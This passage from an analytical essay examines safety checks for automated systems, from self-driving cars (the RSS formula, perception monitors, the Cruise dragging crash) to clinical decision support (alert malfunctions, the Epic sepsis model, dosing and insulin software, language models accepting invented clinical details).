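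Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at no more than a until it responds and then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_f.

Suppose both cars drive at 15 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds and the rear car might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the front car brakes at 8. The rear car covers 7.75 metres before it responds and 32 metres while braking, and the front car covers 14.1 metres. The safe distance is therefore

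7.75 + 32 − 14.1 ≈ 25.7 metres

If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again. If the rear car has stopped, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the front car keeps to the assumptions. The calculation stays manageable in traffic because a car can work out the limit for each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest.

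The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If the rear car can guarantee 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, it needs a gap of only 9.7 metres. If it can guarantee only 4 and the front car could stop instantly, for example by hitting a wall, it needs 39.8 metres. Assuming the worst about everyone makes the proof apply to more situations but makes the car obstruct traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values.

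RSS can stop a planner that tries to drive 15 metres behind the car ahead, but it takes the gap and both speeds from the scene model. If perception reports that a stationary car is moving at 15 metres per second, the rule accepts a gap of 25.7 metres when 39.8 metres are needed. If perception misses the car, there is no gap to calculate. The rule also covers only collisions, so a planner could satisfy it and still pass a stopped school bus when no child is nearby.

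The proposal handles perception separately, by having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. Its safety therefore depends on how independent those subsystems really are.

### Checks on perception itself

A missed object is hard to catch because the planner receives no sign that anything is wrong (*TRIM*, 2026). *TRIM* monitors the activity of a lidar detector's neural network over several frames, since misses often develop gradually as an object becomes hidden or a sensor degrades. On nuScenes recordings, this distinguished failures from normal operation better than a similar monitor that used one frame at a time.

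Another check compares two sensors. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a Volkswagen ID.3 with one network that detects objects in camera images and another that uses lidar. When the car approached a poster, the two networks disagreed, and a monitor flagged this once the poster was within the zone the car needed to keep clear. A disagreement doesn't show which sensor is right, and there is no disagreement if both miss the same person.

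*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies Sha's idea by adding a simple obstacle detector that groups lidar points by their geometry and uses no neural network. The detector doesn't classify obstacles, since a car has to avoid a solid object whether it is a bicycle or a box. If it finds an obstacle that the main system has missed and the car could hit, the car makes a full stop.

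Leaving out classification makes it possible to state in advance what the detector will find. At distance x, it is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y if

y ≥ k x + b

and certain conditions on the sensor and scene hold. The constants k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. For illustration, take k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres. The detector will then find an obstacle half a metre high at 40 metres. With a total delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car can stop within that distance from about 19 metres per second (69 km/h). A person lying on the road might be only 0.3 metres high, which reduces the guaranteed distance to 20 metres and the safe speed to about 13 metres per second (46 km/h).

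The algorithm can process a scan in 40 milliseconds on a single processor core. The paper surveys four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, including Tempe, and in each the system failed to respond to something in its path. These crashes support the choice to back up obstacle detection, although four cases can't show how common such failures are. The guarantee covers only faults in the main detector, not in the lidar that the backup needs. Tian and colleagues' tests with a tilted lidar suggest that a lot can depend on that one sensor.

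A monitor can also try to correct an output instead of stopping the car. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses data to estimate which true states could lie behind each perception output, then gives the controller a corrected state. In simulation, all 54 scenarios were safe with perfect perception, but only nine were safe with the learned perception module. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the remaining 12, the true state lay outside the range estimated from the data, so the proof of safety no longer applied.

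### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the planner a region that should contain another road user's future position, even if the prediction network's own uncertainty is poorly calibrated. An engineer takes n forecasts from a set of recordings that the network did not train on and measures how far each was from the actual position. To allow errors in a share α of cases, the engineer sorts these distances and picks number

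⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in the list, counting from the smallest. With 99 recordings and α = 0.05, this is the 95th. If that distance is 1.8 metres, a circle with a radius of 1.8 metres around the next forecast will contain the road user's actual position with at least 95 percent probability.

This requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, but it doesn't require the errors to follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines cases as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when you change their order. Recordings from quiet, clear streets aren't exchangeable with a drive through fog. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the things that can change between calibration and use.

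Even when the condition holds, the 95 percent is an average. If nine-tenths of the driving is by day, with 99 percent coverage, coverage at night could be 59 percent and the total would still be 95. A very small α also takes a lot of data. For an error rate of one in a million, the procedure needs about a million calibration cases to give a finite region.

The car's own behaviour can also make its calibration data unrepresentative. Suppose the car starts to keep 1.8 metres away from each pedestrian's predicted position, and pedestrians notice that it gives way and step out more often. The recordings used for calibration then no longer represent how they behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, since new data change the car's policy and the new policy changes the data. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved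 My Distribution?*, propose repeating the calibration after each policy change and give conditions under which the process converges.

These methods start from a forecast for a particular road user. If perception misses a pedestrian, there is no forecast for that person, so the planner gets no region to avoid.

### How independent is a learned checker?

Waymo's onboard validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and can block those that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo describes the layer as independent but AI-based, which makes it very different from Sha's simple, verified component. A learned checker can handle questions that are hard to capture in a formula, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down truck, but engineers can't prove that it will catch a given type of error.

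It's also unclear how independent the checker is, since Waymo's world decoder produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. Waymo doesn't explain in its two descriptions whether the checker has its own perception or how often it fails together with the driving model. If the checker relies on the driving model's list of objects, it won't catch a trajectory through a pedestrian missing from that list. The checker is also meant to enforce traffic law, yet Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in the months before the company described it, so it either didn't yet cover that rule or failed to catch the violations.

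The beta-factor model, which reliability engineers use for common-cause failures, shows how much a small overlap matters. If each of two detectors misses an object with probability p, and a share β of the misses has a cause that affects both, then

P(both miss) = β p + ((1 − β) p)²

Suppose each detector misses one object in 1,000.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both miss | Compared with independent detectors |
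|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | The same |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times as often |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 51 times as often |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 201 times as often |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times as often |

With a 5 percent overlap, nearly all joint misses come from the common cause, so a third detector with the same weakness would hardly help. Making both detectors ten times as accurate would reduce joint misses only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for independent detectors. The factor c in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument for testing modules separately would be 51 here, compared with 1.1 in the earlier example.

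Besides glare, common causes include map errors, which can mislead every layer that uses the map, and shared training images, which may cause two networks to do badly with the same kind of pedestrian. For a driver and checker derived from one base model, β could be quite high, but I know of no published figure. Engineers could estimate it by disturbing the raw sensor data, as with the added glare in the previous section, and counting how often both fail.

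### Fallback maneuvers

Once a monitor finds a problem, the agent has to do something safe. For a software agent, this may mean doing nothing. When a check fails in Nowaczyk's agent for overheating batteries, the agent takes no further action except to explain the problem and hand the case to a person. Even then, the battery may keep heating up. Unlike a software agent, a car moving at 15 metres per second can't simply stop acting.

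The industry calls the goal of a car's fallback maneuver a minimal risk condition. The name promises too much, as Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes, because the definition asks only for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, chose its maneuver according to how much of the car still worked:

| Condition of the car | Fallback |
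|---|---|
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, then return for repair |
| Fault that puts safe driving at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

This ranking makes sense for a broken sensor, since a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road and other drivers may hit it. But the ranking depends on the car's condition, not on whether someone might be in front of the car or under it. After a collision, Cruise's software used a separate procedure based on the type of object, the point of impact and the likely severity. In many cases, this procedure also made the car pull over.

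### The Cruise crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who had stopped in the middle of a crosswalk. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, reconstructed the events in a technical report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

The Cruise car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, but after the first collision it classified her only intermittently. It still detected something in the space ahead, much as a simple obstacle detector would, and treated it as a possible person. It began to brake 0.25 seconds before hitting her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h). A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact.

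The most serious error came next, when the car used the object's track from just before the impact to work out where it had been hit. The woman was lying so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car and recorded a side impact. As a result, it chose to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying there, as it would have done after a frontal impact.

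The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this decision did not require it to move. But the map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, and the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable stopping place. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started moving again and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent calls the mistaken side impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either error would apparently have kept the car in place. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The components worked as intended, but their designers hadn't provided for this situation.

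A check meant for something else ended the maneuver. The woman's body resisted the car's motion and made a front wheel spin, and the mismatch in wheel speeds caused the car to enter a degraded state and stop. The software had still not recognised that anyone was under the car, although her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the check worked because it didn't use the scene model. Without it, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres), according to Koopman.

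It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the car hit her would have been just early enough, but she landed in the lane at that moment, so the car would have had to respond instantly. Koopman puts more weight on what happened earlier. Two seconds before the other driver hit the woman, the car's forecasts of their paths were consistent with a collision. The car's scene model was largely correct, but its planner made an error by looking only for conflicts with the car's own path, and the car didn't slow down when the two collided beside it.

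Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 driving systems, estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be two to 20 such collisions over 200 million miles, which is about how far Waymo's cars have traveled without a driver. Cruise reported that with its updated software the car would have stayed where it was.

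Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it has located every pedestrian, including anyone underneath it, and that it wait briefly for remote assistance. The remote staff who could have advised this car connected only after it had started pulling over. Koopman suspects that public anger over stranded robotaxis encouraged designs that cleared the lane quickly. Waiting would block lanes more often, but collisions are rare enough that the increase should be small.

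### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that stops the car too readily creates new dangers. Suppose it checks the road ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and one check in a million gives a false alarm. The car then has one false alarm every 28 hours. In the previous section's invented example, a real undetected object in the car's path reaches the last check once in 56 hours. If the monitor catches 90 percent of these objects, 31 percent of its alarms are real. With one false alarm per 100,000 checks, the share drops to about 4 percent.

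A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would make 360 unnecessary emergency stops a day even at the lower rate. Exponent's report cites research that most drivers respond to an obvious hazard within 1.5 seconds. At 15 metres per second, a following driver who brakes just as hard as the car ahead needs a gap of up to 22.5 metres to avoid a collision, and many drivers leave less.

How a car combines two detectors determines which kind of error it makes. Suppose each detector independently misses one object in 1,000 and reports an object that isn't there in one of every 1,000 clear scenes.

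| The car brakes if | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector reports an object | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| Both detectors report it | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The car could also wait for several frames to confirm an alarm, but this uses up braking distance. Uber's one-second suppression in Tempe is an extreme example of such a delay.

A milder response makes each false alarm less disruptive. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the main system replan instead of stopping the car automatically. The safety layer sends it the constraint its plan violates, and the main system computes a new plan, such as a lane change. The car follows the new plan if the safety layer can verify it, and otherwise stops. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe if the verification is sound, a safe action is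 always available and the safety layer operates within its stated limits.

They also let the safety layer use the main system's lane detection, which a strictly separate checker would not do. This can prevent unnecessary stops for obstacles outside the car's lane. They justify this sharing by showing that lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's outputs. But the two can still use the same sensor data and fail together, for example in glare. The obstacle detector could then miss a stopped car while the lane detector wrongly places that car outside the lane, and the safety layer would not intervene.

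### Operating scope and safety standards

Every guarantee in this section holds only under certain conditions, so developers also restrict where and when a car may drive. A speed limit can keep the car within the range of its obstacle detector, and a ban on driving in fog can keep it close to the conditions in its calibration data. Waymo's interim response to the flood-water recall was a restriction of this kind. Restrictions are quick to introduce and don't require repairs to the planner. But the car has to recognise when it is leaving its operating scope, which again depends on perception. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a simple form of this check in a laboratory system whose cars had been colliding because a camera misjudged their positions. In the revised system, the vision software reported its confidence in each car's position, and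 the system stopped any car whose position was too uncertain.

ISO 26262 is one of three standards that address different parts of the problem. It covers hardware failures and software bugs in a car's electronics. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, it sets targets for hardware failure rates based on the risk and requires a disciplined process for specifying, building and testing software. It also lets developers divide a strict safety requirement between two redundant parts, but only if they show that the parts are sufficiently independent. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that no standard yet covered whether a self-driving car makes safe decisions when everything works as designed.

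ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, because the design or its sensors aren't good enough for the situation. Developers following it look for conditions that could trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from known conditions, test for unknown ones, and continue monitoring after release. UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. It doesn't prescribe a particular technology or a number of test miles.

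| Standard | What it would ask about the Cruise crash |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Did a component or a piece of software malfunction? |
| ISO 21448 | Had Cruise considered a person lying too close to the bumper for the lidar to detect? |
| UL 4600 | What evidence supported the claim that pulling over after a collision is safe? |

Exponent found no malfunction, so ISO 26262's question would have revealed little about this crash. The other two are much more relevant. But a safety case depends on the quality of its evidence, which for a learned checker would have to include how often the checker and the driving model fail together.

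## Clinical decision support from patient record to recommendation

Clinical decision support software turns a patient's record into an alert, a risk estimate or a recommended treatment. It can apply its rules correctly and still recommend the wrong drug because an entry in the record is wrong, missing or late, just as a planner can choose the wrong action because its scene model is inaccurate.

### Errors that stay in the record

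Denmark's health registers are among the most complete in the world, but many of their entries are wrong. *Erroneous data* (Kristiansen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2022) cites findings that 12 percent of the patients in the diabetes register did not have diabetes, and that 36 percent of diagnoses in a register of congenital heart disease were misclassified. In a study of patients from 20 countries, 62 percent of those with a recorded diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease did not have it.

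A diagnosis usually reaches the software as a code that is either present or absent. The code is the same whether the doctor was nearly certain or only suspected the disease, so the software can't give a doubtful diagnosis less weight.

A false diagnosis in a patient's record supplies the same wrong input at every visit, unlike a pedestrian missed in a single camera frame. Random errors in training data may do little harm because a model can still learn the right pattern on average, but that averaging doesn't correct an error in one patient's record. In Denmark, staff correct an error by adding a later note and leave the original entry in place. Hospitals also share data automatically, which copies the error into other systems.

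Some patient records lack distinctions that a decision depends on. *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* (Trafton, Martins and colleagues, 2010) describes software for opioid prescribing at US veterans' clinics, where the record didn't distinguish allergies from other bad reactions to a drug. The designers treated every such entry as an allergy. This is the cautious choice, but it can rule out a useful painkiller because the drug once made the patient sick. The clinical guideline's developers also concluded that the record alone didn't contain enough information to decide accurately whether to raise, lower or stop a dose.

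Much of the rest is free text, which software has to turn into separate fields before a rule can use it. Buddenkotte, Apostolova and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time structuring of the clinical information section for dopamine transporter SPECT reporting*, trained a small language model to do this for reports on a brain scan that helps to diagnose Parkinson's disease. In notes from a second hospital, 6 percent of the extracted items needed correction, but because each patient had nearly six items on average, 25 percent of patients had at least one item that needed it.

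In one case, the note mentioned "changes in behaviour/gait", and the model filed both under cognitive impairment. A change in gait is a movement symptom, so a true observation became evidence for a different kind of problem. Omissions can be harder to spot. The program lists drugs that interfere with the scan, such as the antidepressant bupropion. If the model missed bupropion but extracted the patient's other drugs, the list would be empty, just as it would be for a patient who takes no interfering drugs. In the first hospital's test notes, the language model made errors in 41 of 290 cases, but its output was better than the expert's annotation in 40 others.

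### Alerts that stop without warning

A correct record can still produce the wrong alert if the software no longer interprets an entry correctly. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

Amiodarone, a heart drug, can damage the thyroid, so the hospital had an alert that suggested a yearly thyroid test for patients who had taken it for at least a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the alert still checked for 40. Existing patients kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but their first alerts weren't due for a year. The change therefore had no visible effect for a year, then the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones.

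One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed during a demonstration, and staff repaired it the next day. The researchers compared the number of alerts with the number expected from normal periods and estimated that 9,774, or 29 percent, were missing. The missing alerts concerned fewer than 9,774 patients, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

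The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and found that one for lead testing in two-year-olds had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. The official change log had no relevant entry, but old backup tapes showed that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident, one on the child's gender and one on smoking status. Neither condition specified a value to match, so the rule could never be satisfied. About 177,000 alerts failed to appear over 850 days, while the alerts for children aged one, three and four worked normally.

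The other two failures produced too many alerts, and users complained almost at once. In one, after a software upgrade, the system suggested mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other, a server restarted and a drug classification service began returning no drugs for the antiplatelet classes, which include aspirin. The hospital's software treated the empty result as correct, so it recommended antiplatelet treatment for heart patients who were already on it and produced nearly four times the usual number of alerts for 19 days.

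A coding error can suppress an alert or trigger one, depending on the rule. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) adds cases in which the software recognised the right ingredient but ignored how the patient took it. Together, the two sets of cases cover all four possibilities.

| | Rule looks for patients who take the drug | Rule looks for patients who don't take the drug |
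|---|---|---|
| Software fails to recognise the drug | No thyroid alert for new amiodarone patients | Advice to start antiplatelet drugs for patients already taking them |
| Software counts a different product as the drug | Advice to monitor blood levels for patients using cyclosporine eye drops | No stop-smoking alert for smokers using a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes |

The last case shows how a rule can fail even when nobody edits it. Varenicline tablets help people stop smoking, and the rule's list included every product containing varenicline. When a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes went on sale, the drug database automatically added it to the list. One of the researchers found the error after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

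Such malfunctions seem to be common. In the 2016 survey, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers had experienced at least one, though people who have had problems may be more likely to answer. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues later analysed 68 cases from 14 US sites. The most common causes were rules that staff had built or designed wrongly, followed by new codes. Silent failures are probably underrepresented, because users reported most of the cases and a doctor has little reason to report an alert that never appeared.

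Counting alerts can reveal a silent failure, but the count also changes for other reasons. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. One of them, which warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the infection, began firing much more often in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software. The alert fired more often because the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at around that time, which changed the precautions that patients needed.

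### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment improves survival, so hospitals want a warning before the damage is obvious. Epic, a large supplier of patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that regularly calculates a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2021 validation at the University of Michigan, the model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while flagging 18 percent of all hospital stays.

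*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external estimates for this first version ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. Part of this variation comes from which predictions the researchers counted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the same model on the same 77,582 hospital stays with three cutoffs.

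| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which measures a substance that often rises in sepsis. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. In the last row, 5 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the 4.9 percent in the whole group, so an alert at that stage gave almost no information about whether a patient had sepsis.

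The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score. The model's apparent prediction was then partly based on the doctor's own suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) points out that a prediction at that stage is unlikely to make a difference.

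This also makes the model a poor safeguard against a missed diagnosis. If nobody suspects sepsis, nobody orders the tests, and the score stays lower than it otherwise would. The doctor and the model then miss the same patient for the same reason.

Borrowed suspicion may not explain the whole drop. Earlier predictions are also based on less data. In addition, Kamran and colleagues took each patient's highest score before the cutoff, so patients observed for longer had more chances to reach a high one. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours into their stay, while other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours. This difference in observation time could help explain how the AUROC fell below 0.5.

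Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. For predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the second version's AUROC was only slightly lower, between 0.80 and 0.90. The second version therefore seems to depend much less on clinicians' orders.

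*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. The study ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing anyone the scores, so the model couldn't influence care. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order. Leaving out predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics caused no such drop. The lactate result is hard to interpret because a measure of the model's precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time, which suggests that the cutoff also changed which patients were being compared.

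Even a model that ranks patients well can produce mostly false alarms, because few patients have sepsis. If a share p of patients has sepsis, the model flags a share s of them, and it correctly leaves a share c of the others alone, then the share of flagged patients who have sepsis is

s p / (s p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

In Michigan, p was 4.1 percent, and Wong and colleagues set the threshold to make s 60 percent. With c at 83 percent, the formula gives 13 percent, which matches their result. The best of the four systems reached 26 percent. The threshold needed for an s of 60 percent also ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 20 would count as an alarm in Michigan but not at Emory.

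Late data cause another gap, because the second version can't give a reliable score in the first hour until a blood count result arrives. In Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients met the criteria before then, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the analysis. If the model gave timely warnings for 60 percent of the rest, it caught only 42 percent of all sepsis cases in time.

In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, compared with 95 on the improved second version. Other Epic models also perform worse than a single good result might suggest. TechTarget reports on a review of 22 external validations of Epic's tools in which no model had a mean AUROC above 0.79.

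### A dose from one blood sample

Dosing software turns an error in the patient record into a specific dose recommendation. For some drugs, doctors measure the concentration in a patient's blood and adjust the dose to keep it within a target range. *System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System* (Rigamonti, Pétermann and colleagues, 2026) describes Tucuxi-CDSS, which automates this process for places with few specialists. The system often receives poor data, and the paper cites findings that staff draw up to 60 percent of samples at an unsuitable time.

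The software first checks its inputs. It rejects impossible dates and compares each concentration with the range expected in typical patients. A value in the lowest or highest tenth produces a warning, and one in the lowest or highest hundredth produces a stronger warning. If a patient characteristic is missing, the software usually fills in the population median and says so in its report. It then estimates how this patient's body handles the drug, by combining the sample with data from earlier patients, and predicts the concentration under each permitted dose. Each dose gets the score

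1 − (ln(C / T))² / (½ ln(U / L))²

where C is the predicted concentration, T the ideal one, and L and U the limits of the target range. A dose that hits the ideal scores 1, and the software rejects any dose whose prediction falls outside the range.

Suppose a patient takes 400 mg a day of imatinib, a cancer drug with a target range of 1,100 to 2,000 micrograms per litre. The patient's true concentration is 1,400, but somebody records it as 700. If concentration rises in proportion to dose, 800 mg should bring 700 up to 1,400, so 800 mg scores 0.96. That dose would actually raise the patient's concentration to 2,800, far above the range. The real software would probably react less strongly, because it also uses data from earlier patients. But the score measures only how well the dose fits the estimate, so it can be nearly perfect when the estimate is wrong.

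The researchers tested the system against a human expert on 60 simulated patients, with errors deliberately added to the data.

| | Software | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty data flagged | 53% | 45% |
| Sound data correctly left alone | 83% | 100% |
| Patients who reached the target range | 55% | 37% |
| Patients moved out of the target range by the new dose | 4 | 0 |

The software found more of the planted errors than the expert did, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95 percent intervals overlap widely (35 to 70 percent for the software, 30 to 61 percent for the expert). The evidence that the software was better at reaching the target range is somewhat stronger (p = 0.046).

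All four harmful changes began with a false value that passed the checks. A check against typical patients can catch an absurd value but not a plausible error, and a single sample seldom shows whether the measurement is wrong or the patient is unusual. Only about 13 patients (22 percent) were within the range at the start, so the software moved roughly three in ten of them out of it. Rigamonti and colleagues reply that the concentrations stayed within what patients generally tolerate, and that leaving doses alone would have kept most patients off target. Both points are fair, but they favour a more cautious rule for patients who already seem to be on target, perhaps one that requires a second sample before any change.

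### Automated insulin delivery

Unlike the systems described so far, automated insulin delivery acts without waiting for a clinician's decision. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a controller predicts future levels and sets the pump's insulin dose. Most systems still rely on the user to report meals. The controller also tracks insulin still active from earlier doses, limits how much it gives, and stops delivery when it predicts that glucose will fall too low.

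A simplified correction dose is

(measured glucose − target) / sensitivity − active insulin

where sensitivity is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin causes. Take a target of 110 milligrams per decilitre, a sensitivity of 50 and no active insulin. If glucose is actually 110 but the sensor reports 200, the formula gives 1.8 units. That would lower the true level by 90, to about 20, which can be fatal. If the controller gives only 60 percent of the calculated correction, the level falls to 56, which is still low but much less dangerous.

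A cap on the insulin dose does not protect against a false low reading. If glucose is 250 and the sensor reads 65, the controller stops the insulin, and the cap always allows a dose of zero. Without insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours.

Feedback doesn't remove a constant sensor error either. If a controller works well and holds the reading at 110, the true level settles at 170 when the sensor reads 60 too low and at 50 when it reads 60 too high. The loop corrects for meals and exercise, but finding the sensor error takes a separate measurement, such as a finger-prick test.

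In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give false low readings for extended periods. It traced the problem to one production line and estimated that about three million sensors in the United States were affected. Abbott had received reports of 736 serious adverse events worldwide and seven deaths that might be connected with the fault. Many people act on the readings themselves, and a false low can lead them to eat sugar they don't need or skip insulin, so the totals don't show how often an automated pump passed the error on.

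### Language models and false details

A language model can read notes that a fixed rule can't use, but it may also build on a false statement in them. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks during clinical decision support*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short cases that each contained one invented test, sign or disease, and counted how often six models accepted the invention and elaborated on it. The rates ranged from 50 to 82 percent. Adding a warning about unreliable details to the prompt reduced the average rate from 66 to 44 percent, and the best model's rate from 53 to 23 percent.

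These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The test was also easier in one respect than catching many real errors, because a model with enough medical knowledge can recognise that a disease doesn't exist. To detect that a real diagnosis belongs to another patient, the model must also compare it with the rest of the record.

In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that searches the whole records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. These records often cover years of treatment and contain hundreds of documents. The agent planned its searches, repeated them if the results were insufficient, and followed written instructions for each type of clinical question. It agreed with the experts' final answer on 80.1 percent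 of 469 questions, compared with 75.8 percent when the model was given as much of the record as possible at once.

In the run that the researchers examined for errors, the agent was wrong on 12.2 percent of questions, similar to the 13.6 percent on which two experts had disagreed before they settled on an answer. But the agent's errors were more often clinically significant (33 of 57) than the experts' disagreements (12 of 64). The agent made clinically significant errors almost as often on simple questions that required looking up one record (7.0 percent) as on those that required applying a clinical rule to the whole history (7.8 percent).

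Moll and colleagues also checked whether the documents the agent retrieved supported its answers. When an answer had no support at all, the agent had usually failed to find the relevant document. This error resembles missing a pedestrian, because an agent that doesn't find an earlier treatment may conclude that the patient never had it. Citations help a reader check an answer, but they don't prove it right. At least half of the answers that differed from the experts' had full support in the retrieved documents, although some of those differences were acceptable interpretations or mistakes by the experts.

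### Why clinical errors are harder to catch than driving errors

Hours pass between two potassium tests, which is already much slower than the feedback a car receives, but a missing thyroid reminder may have no visible effect for years. By then, many other things have happened to the patient, so it is difficult to connect the harm with the software.

The correct answer may also remain unknown. After a crash, investigators can establish where the pedestrian was, but experts don't fully agree on which patients had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and found sepsis in 2.9, 2.0 and 1.2 percent of them. The model's scores were identical each time, but its AUROC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. Oracle substitution isn't possible when the correct answer depends on which definition is used.

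Some definitions of sepsis include the clinicians' response. The one that Wong and colleagues used requires both a culture and antibiotics. If the model gives a septic patient a low score and the doctor also misses the sepsis, so that nobody treats it, the patient counts as not having had it and the low score counts as correct. A good warning may also count as a false alarm, because it leads to treatment that prevents organ damage and the patient never meets the criteria. A hospital can't check for this by replaying the illness without the warning, as a simulator can with a drive.

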